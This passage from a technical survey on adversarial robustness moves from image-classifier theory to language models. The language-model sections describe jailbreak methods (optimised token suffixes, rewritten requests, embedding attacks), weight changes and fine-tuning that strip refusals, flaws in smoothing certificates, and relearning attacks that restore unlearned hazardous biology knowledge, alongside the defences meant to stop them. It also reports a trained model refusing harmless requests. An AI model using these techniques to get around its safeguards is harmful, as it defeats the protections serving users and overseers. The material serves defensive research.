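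The usual budgets are still fairly safe for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255, about three times the usual budget, reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. In their ImageNet example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took an L2 change of 19, while the largest certified radius in the previous section was 3. However, a much smaller change could remove a small object, so the safe radius varies by picture.

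### The law of robustness

Smoothness also has a cost in model size. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered a model with p weights that learns from n examples, each with d input numbers. The labels contain random noise with variance σ². If the model's mean squared training error is below σ² by some amount η, it has fitted part of the noise. They proved that, with high probability, every such model has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

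(η/σ) · √(nd/p)

leaving out constants and logarithms. Fitting n labels usually takes about n weights, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about nd. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels. The square root is 28 for a model with 60,000 weights and falls to 1 only at 47 million. Halving the Lipschitz constant takes four times as many weights.

The proof makes three assumptions. The labels must be noisy. The weights must have a limited size, and the model's output must change smoothly with them. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant over most inputs. Precisely, the chance that it differs from its average by t or more is at most 2e^(−dt²/2cL²), where c depends on the data. Mixtures of such distributions also qualify. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

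1. Suppose the labels are random, either +1 or −1. A function that is nearly constant can rarely match both, so one fixed function has a chance of at most about e^(−nd/L²) of matching all n labels.
2. A model with p weights can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions.
3. One of these functions is likely to match the labels only if p is at least nd/L². Solving for L gives the bound.

Bubeck and Sellke also showed that the law is close to the best possible. Placing a smooth bump at each training point, with height equal to that point's label, fits the data with a small Lipschitz constant and uses n(d + 1) parameters.

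The law describes how smoothness scales with size, but it gives no useful minimum for a real network. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to models with several outputs and to examples that depend on earlier ones, and it gives explicit constants. With c = 1, the proven minimum is at least 512 times smaller than the value from the formula above, so the minimum for MNIST drops from 28 to at most 0.055.

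The right dimension to use for photographs is also unclear. Bubeck and Sellke guessed that ImageNet's effective dimension is about a hundredth of its pixel count. Robust ImageNet models would then need 10 to 100 billion weights, while the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They call this comparison highly speculative. With a dimension of 40, near the upper end of Pope and colleagues' estimates, nd is only about 560 million, and networks of that size already existed.

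A model can avoid the bound by not fitting the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training early does this. That is consistent with the finding that early stopping prevents most robust overfitting. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption and gets a much weaker law. For arbitrary data, its bound grows only as n^(1/d), which is 1.01 for MNIST.

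### From training images to new ones

The law is about how a model fits its training data, and Bubeck and Sellke left open how it relates to robustness on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two. If a model has Lipschitz constant L and mean squared training error R, an attack of size ρ can raise its training error to at most

(√R + Lρ)²

The error on new data cannot be below σ², because nobody can predict the noise. If σ² is 0.25, R is 0.04 and Lρ is 0.1, the error under attack is at most 0.09 on the training data but at least 0.25 on new data. A smooth model that has fitted noise therefore looks more robust on its training data than it is.

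More and colleagues then derive lower bounds on L. The general bound still grows as n^(1/d). For models with a small loss under attack, the bound levels off at a constant divided by ρ as n increases. Neither bound includes the number of weights, so they don't show that a larger model would be more robust on new images. The results cover only squared error, and the paper has no experiments.

### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

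Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved limits that hold for every classifier, whatever its size or training. Their theorem for images treats each image as a point in a cube, with every colour value between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest value of the probability density of class c, where a density of 1 everywhere would make all images equally likely. Take any classifier that assigns label c to at most half the cube. With a probability of at least

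1 − U · e^(−2πε²) / (2πε)

a random input from class c is either misclassified already or within an L2 distance of ε from an input with a different label.

The proof uses concentration of measure: in high dimensions, most of the volume tends to lie close to any set that is not too small. The classifier assigns labels other than c to at least half the cube. A geometric inequality shows that the points within ε of that half fill all but e^(−2πε²)/(2πε) of the cube. An input from class c is safe only if it lies in the remainder, and the probability of that is at most U times the remainder's volume.

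If U is 1, at least 93% of inputs are vulnerable at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, however smooth the loss surface. But the theorem counts every change of label as adversarial, even when the true class has also changed and the new label is correct. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, avoid this by starting from the classifier's errors. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) explains that if the inputs are concentrated in this geometric sense, the error rate sets a minimum on the risk under attack. Gilmer and colleagues proved this for two spheres.

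### Why the theorems may not apply to photographs

The cube theorem weakens quickly as U grows. Suppose all images in a class are equally likely, except that no colour value can be in the brightest 1% of its range. With 3,072 values, the class fills only 4 parts in 100 trillion of the cube, and U is about 26 trillion. The formula then gives a positive probability only for changes longer than 2.1, more than four times the usual budget. Real photographs are far more restricted.

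Shafahi and colleagues recognised this, and also showed that high dimension alone is not the cause. Doubling a picture's width and height by copying pixels also doubles the L2 change needed to fool every possible classifier, so the change per pixel stays the same. They also compared CIFAR-10 with MNIST digits enlarged to 56 pixels a side, which have almost the same number of dimensions. The CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool, even after adversarial training. They suggest this is partly because photographs are more varied and so have a smaller U. They call the question of inevitability ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the distance measure.

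Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. They proved that if a classifier errs on at most a share δ of inputs under L2 changes up to ε, at least one class has 1 − δ of its probability in a set whose volume is at most

C · e^(−dε)

where C is the volume that the classifier assigns to that class. Inputs are scaled to have length at most 1. The reason is that safe inputs must lie at least ε inside the region with their label, and nearly all of a high-dimensional region's volume is close to its surface.

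Small volume alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore also require each class to have at least 1 − δ of its probability in its own set and at most γ of its probability within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier then exists that errs on at most δ + γ of inputs under attack.

They give an example on a sphere. Class 1 lies within a distance of 0.1 of one pole, with a density that rises without limit towards the pole, and class 2 is uniform over the rest. The bound that Shafahi and colleagues proved for spheres gives no limit here because the unbounded density makes U infinite. A flat cut between the classes works well, since a change of 0.01 can move only a tenth of class 1 and, in high dimensions, almost none of class 2 to the boundary.

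So the two sets of theorems conflict only if someone applies the impossibility results to data that don't meet their conditions. Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, but its low estimated dimension and the robustness of human vision suggest that a robust classifier exists. Pal and colleagues' theorem doesn't provide a general way to find one.

### Finding a robust classifier

In theory, making a classifier robust to small changes need not move its decision boundary far. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares two classifiers for a two-class problem. The first makes the fewest errors on unaltered inputs, and the second makes the fewest under attacks of size ε. If the classifiers can have boundaries of any shape, the two boundaries differ by at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times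 ε if the first classifier's boundary is smooth.

However, the constant depends on the data, and the number of training examples the guarantee requires grows exponentially with the dimension d, as about ε^(−Cd) with C between 1.5 and 3. For ε = 0.1, C = 2 and only ten dimensions, that is about 10²⁰ examples.

In *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) studied how to compute a robust classifier. They describe many adversarial examples as lying on tiny "islands" where the classifier gives a different answer. The vote in randomised smoothing removes these islands. This works for linear classifiers, but more complicated classifiers can have real features that are just as thin.

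If a class occupies a flat band r/100 wide and we add noise with standard deviation r to an input in the band, only about 0.4% of the noisy copies stay inside it, so the vote erases the class. The vote removes a thin band that belongs there just as it removes an island that does not. To measure this effect, Lange and colleagues give each classifier a number K such that, for every distance r, at most a fraction Kr of inputs lies within r of its boundary. A single flat boundary through the centre of Gaussian data has a K of about 0.8, and additional boundaries raise it. Smoothing with noise of standard deviation σ can add an error of around Kσ.

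Their alternative is to learn a polynomial Q(x, a) with one extra input, a, that roughly represents distance to the boundary. Q(x, 0) is the prediction for x. The method makes this prediction as accurate as possible while requiring Q to change at least as fast with a as it does with x:

‖∇ₓQ‖ ≤ ∂Q/∂a

Suppose we move from x to a point y at most r away while lowering a from r to 0. Lowering a reduces Q by at least as much as moving to y can raise it, so Q(y, 0) is at most Q(x, r). By the same argument, Q(y, 0) is at least Q(x, −r), so these two values bound every prediction within r of x. Calculating the exact highest and lowest predictions within that distance would be NP-hard.

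The method also keeps the average gap between the two values small, then turns the predictions into labels using random thresholds. The label can change within r of x only if the threshold falls inside the gap there. Unlike a limit on the Lipschitz constant, this allows a sharp boundary. In one dimension, for example, Q(x, a) = F(x + a) meets the condition for any rising curve F, however steep. If F is a sharp step, the gap is large only within r of the step.

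The real method relaxes the condition slightly and smooths Q a little. Lange and colleagues proved that the resulting classifier's error is at most ε above that of the best classifier with the same K, and that the share of inputs within r of its boundary is only proportional to Kr. So the gain in robustness doesn't require a large loss of accuracy.

This is a theoretical result, and the method is far too slow for images. For small r, the running time grows roughly as d^(K²/ε²). With K = 1, an allowed extra error of ε = 0.1 and d = 3,072 dimensions, the method takes about 10³⁴⁹ steps. Known lower bounds suggest that a broad family of algorithms cannot run much faster on this general problem. The proof also assumes Gaussian data, which spread out in every direction, unlike photographs.

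## Does the same picture hold for language models?

Much of this also holds for language models, but there is less evidence. Smoothing makes the models harder to attack, although some attacks still work. Small deliberate changes to a model's weights can remove its refusals, though small random ones do not. The largest difference from images is that there is no agreed measure of a small change to text, so it is harder to say what a defence covers. Most of the experiments below used open models from 2023 and 2024 with 8 billion weights or fewer.

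### Where the input surface is

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker cannot take a small gradient step through text. But the model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and its later layers compute further lists called activations. The input loss surface is defined over these continuous spaces. Real prompts are isolated points on it, and almost all other points correspond to no text.

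The usual attack on a chat model is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to fulfil a harmful request it was trained to refuse. Attackers often choose the opening words of a compliant reply and search for a prompt that makes the model likely to produce them. This search lowers the loss on those words, whereas an attack on an image classifier raises the loss on the correct label.

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) compares two sets of changes an attacker may make to a prompt. The first lets the attacker add a fixed number of tokens to the end. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token endings. The second lets the attacker move each token's embedding anywhere within a small ball, as with the pixels of an image.

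Neither set captures what people mean by a small change. Deleting the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can preserve it even if every word is different. A jailbreak also doesn't have to be a small change, because the model should refuse a harmful request however much text surrounds it.

An adversarial region in embedding space is a connected set of inputs for which the model complies when it should refuse. Someone typing a prompt can reach only the isolated points in the region that match real tokens, but someone who runs the model on their own computer can give it any embeddings. For text, we have to define "connected" by choosing which edits count as a single step, such as replacing one token, and a different choice would give different regions.

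### Sharpness along a jailbreak

Walter and colleagues tested whether their uncanny valleys, the flat regions where image classifiers are confidently wrong, also appear in language models. They attacked Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B for 100 steps on the first 100 prompts of a standard benchmark. At each step, they measured relative sharpness per token and the loss on the reply the attacker wanted.

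For Vicuna, average sharpness rose and then slowly fell. The pattern was weaker for Guanaco, and for Llama 2 sharpness stayed comparatively high throughout. But Walter and colleagues found individual attacks on each model in which sharpness rose and then fell. They attribute the missing valleys to the discrete input and weak attacks, and expect stronger attacks to reach the valleys.

The curvature formula fits this explanation, because sharpness vanishes only when the model is almost certain of each token, and a loss of 0.5 per token corresponds to a typical probability of only 61%. But the result is weak evidence that language models have such valleys. Only one of three models showed the pattern clearly on average, and a few example paths cannot show how common it is. Walter and colleagues also compare the curves with those of adversarially trained image networks, on the grounds that the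 chat models had been aligned, but ordinary safety training does not search for worst-case inputs.

The theory also covers less for language models. The formula for the last layer applies to any model that ends in a softmax, but the argument that earlier layers inherit their curvature from the last one is less general. In their later paper, Walter and colleagues note that attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different tokens, can add curvature of its own.

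The 2024 version suggested using sharpness to detect jailbreaks, since most of the adversarial prompts were in sharp regions. The detector proposed for images looked for unusually flat regions instead. A sharpness-based detector for language models might stop working once attacks improved.

### Training on perturbed embeddings

Adversarial training on text is slow because each attack must search through combinations of tokens. Xhonneux and colleagues instead perturb the embeddings, using ten gradient steps to make a harmful reply more likely. Their first method, CAT, then updates the model to make a refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely under that perturbation. It also trains on ordinary helpful conversations so the model does not learn to refuse everything. Their second method, CAPO, replaces those conversations with a loss that keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

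An earlier method, R2D2, trained on attacks made of real tokens. It needed about 166 million passes through the model, compared with 234,000 for CAT and 553,000 for CAPO.

The table shows how often two attacks succeeded on 40 harmful requests. One attack adds an optimised string of tokens to the request, and the other uses a second language model to rewrite the request. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10. The last column gives the share of harmless requests that the model answered.

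| Model and training | Added string | Rewritten request | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 90% | 54.3% | 6.7 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 50.7% | 5.8 | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini, original | 25% | 40% | 69.4% | 8.1 | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5% | 40% | 67.3% | 7.4 | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 67.2% | 7.5 | 90% |
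| Zephyr-7B, original | 75% | 87.5% | 60.3% | 7.3 | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, perturbed embeddings | 5% | 10% | 56.7% | 5.5 | 99% |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 0% | 60% | 61.7% | 5.7 | 42.5% |

The gains are large, and the perturbations seem to cause them, because training with the CAPO loss but no attack left robustness almost unchanged. But CAT hardly protected Mistral against rewritten requests, and every trained model got worse at conversation. R2D2 had partly learned to react to the style of a request. It refused "Tell me a story" but would answer the same request, or a harmful one, if the request began with "Could you please".

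Surprisingly, this training helps against text attacks at all. The permitted perturbations were between 0.05 and 0.3 times the average length of an embedding. Two tokens with perpendicular embeddings of average length are 1.4 times that length apart, which is 5 to 28 times the permitted distance. Smoothness within that distance therefore does not guarantee robustness to replacing even one token.

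*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation. For a simplified transformer without the usual nonlinearities, it proves an upper bound on the error under attacks on the original input, and the bound falls as the embedding perturbations used in training grow. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between the losses under embedding attacks and under text attacks, though their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only four models.

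An embedding attack with no limit on the perturbation broke every model they trained. Adversarial training had moved the adversarial regions further away, as it does for images, but had not removed them. Later work has returned to using some real text. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a successor, MixAT, that adds token attacks to the embedding attacks and gets better results in a similar running time.

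### Training on perturbed activations

Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation deeper into the model. Casper and colleagues (2024) did this without targeting a particular bad output, while Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) targeted specific harmful replies. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives typical settings. The attack takes 16 gradient steps to find a perturbation with an L2 norm below 6, which it adds to the embeddings and to the activations at layers 8, 16 and 24. Training then makes the harmless reply more likely and the harmful one less likely despite the perturbation.

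One perturbation to the model's activations is meant to stand in for many different prompts. However, activations can take values that no prompt produces, so some of the training may go towards cases that can't arise from typed input.

*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) says the method needs more than 150,000 training examples and can severely reduce a model's usefulness. It proposes a rival method that trains on personality traits, and reports comparable robustness with a thousandth of the data. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) drops the fixed harmful replies to cover a wider range of behaviour, and reports much better resistance to jailbreaks without excessive refusals. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation needed, but tested its method only on language models used as classifiers. Most of these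 favourable results come from the people proposing the variant, so they are weaker evidence than results from an outside group's attacks would be.

### Voting over altered prompts

SmoothLLM, proposed by Robey and colleagues (2023), adapts randomised smoothing to text. It makes N copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and collects the model's replies. It then returns a reply that agrees with the majority on whether to comply. A few typos often disable an optimised adversarial string but leave an ordinary request readable.

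Let α be the probability that the attack fails on one altered copy. The defence works if the attack fails on at least half of them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the probability of this as

Σ (N choose t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

With ten copies, the defence works 99.4% of the time when α = 0.8 but only 37% of the time when α = 0.4, slightly worse than with a single copy. Voting strengthens whichever result is already more likely, and it multiplies the number of model runs.

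To guarantee a high α, Robey and colleagues assumed that an attack always fails once k of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, say this rarely holds in practice. They instead allow a small chance that the attack still works after the changes, and estimate that chance from how real attacks behave. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) points out that the original guarantee also requires the adversarial text to be in a fragile ending. A persuasive request in plain English has no such ending, and a model can read it despite a few typos, so the certificate does not apply and the model is no safer against the request than it was before.

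Certificates for images cover every change within a radius. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) tries to do the same for text, measuring the size of a change by the number of edited tokens. It makes copies of the text and keeps a random selection of the meaningful tokens in each, so that many copies contain no edited tokens.

Suppose a prompt has 50 such tokens and each copy keeps 5. If an attacker edits one token, 90% of the copies avoid it. In the worst case, the other 10% all switch from the winning answer to the runner-up, so the winner needs a lead of more than 20 points. Six edits require a lead of more than 97 points, and seven cannot be certified even if the vote is unanimous. The condition printed in the paper is more lenient and appears to be wrong, since it would accept any lead when half the copies contain an edited token. A certificate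 for six edits does not cover a completely rewritten prompt. Also, a model given only 5 of the 50 tokens may not understand the request.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) describes a smoothing defence that disrupts prompts and then repairs them, and reports success even against attacks designed to defeat it.

### The safety basin

An attacker who can change a model's weights can make it give harmful responses without a clever prompt. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which training GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%.

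In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four chat models in random directions, by up to half the size of each layer, and tested each altered model on 80 harmful requests. The models kept refusing near their original weights, but beyond a certain distance their safety collapsed almost at once. Peng and colleagues call the safe area a safety basin and measure it with VISAGE, the average safety margin over the sampled weights.

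The basin resembles the flat areas around images in a confident classifier, but part of its shape comes from how replies are scored. Peng and colleagues scored each reply as a pass or a fail by looking for refusal phrases. Chen and colleagues found similar basins for knowledge, mathematics and coding when they scored answers as right or wrong, but a smooth surface when they used probabilities. They argue that the basins are still real because the wording of answers often changes inside them while the answers stay correct.

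As with noise added to images, the effects of random changes to a model's weights are a poor guide to the effects of deliberate ones. With 7 billion weights, a random change typically moves only about 1/84,000 of its length along any chosen direction. For one model, Chen and colleagues showed with 99% confidence that small changes in more than 90% of random directions leave refusals unchanged. But when they searched for the worst direction, even a small change destroyed every ability they tested. Ten steps of training on harmful examples moved the weights in a direction that quickly removed the refusals but left the other abilities intact.

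*AsFT* (2025) found a similar asymmetry. The basin is wide along the line between a model's weights before and after safety training, and narrow in harmful directions perpendicular to that line. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a VISAGE score of 56.1 for its method, well above the scores of the alternatives it tested. The score averages over random directions, so it does not show that the model would stay safe after harmful training.

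Chen and colleagues argue that weak spots in the weights imply weak spots in the input, because changing the embedding layer can have the same effect as changing its input. But the equivalent input is generally a blend of tokens that can't be typed, so the argument does not yield a text jailbreak.

### Making unlearning last

Unlearning methods train a model to lose specific knowledge, such as information useful for making biological weapons. A little further training on the same material, called a relearning attack, often brings the knowledge back. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) treats this as an attack on the weights and defends against it with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Here SAM shifts the weights a distance ρ in the direction that most undoes the forgetting.

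They tested this on Zephyr-7B with questions about hazardous biology. Lower accuracy means better forgetting. The last three columns show accuracy after one round of training on 20, 40 or 60 examples of the forgotten material. NPO is the unlearning method without smoothing.

| Method | MMLU | After unlearning | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% |
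| NPO with SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% |
| NPO with random weight noise | 41% | 26% | 35% | 50% | 59% |
| NPO with a curvature penalty | 43% | 25% | 38% | 56% | 57% |
| NPO with averaged weights | 46% | 26% | 31% | 55% | 60% |

SAM nearly stops the 20-example attack, but its advantage against the 60-example attack is only 8 points. A larger ρ might protect against longer attacks, but when Fan and colleagues raised it from 0.01 to 0.1, the model forgot less even before the attack. Smoothing the loss with respect to the weights also helped against an optimised adversarial prompt, which recovered knowledge from the NPO model but not from the one trained with SAM.

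Later results are mixed. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that NPO with SAM matches tamper-resistant training, which takes much more compute. But *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that SAM's gains were small and inconsistent across settings, and often came with a loss of usefulness. In image classifiers, *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that the sharpness-aware version usually recovered less, but for two of the three methods the difference was mostly about one or two points.

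A model can also resist relearning because it has stopped working properly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found that those with badly damaged general behaviour recovered little. Two versions with more targeted changes regained 27 and 30 points of accuracy on the forgotten material. Fan and colleagues' comparison largely avoids this problem, since SAM lowered the MMLU score by only two points. However, NPO alone left the score at 44%, compared with 57% for another unlearning method, so it had removed more than the hazardous knowledge.
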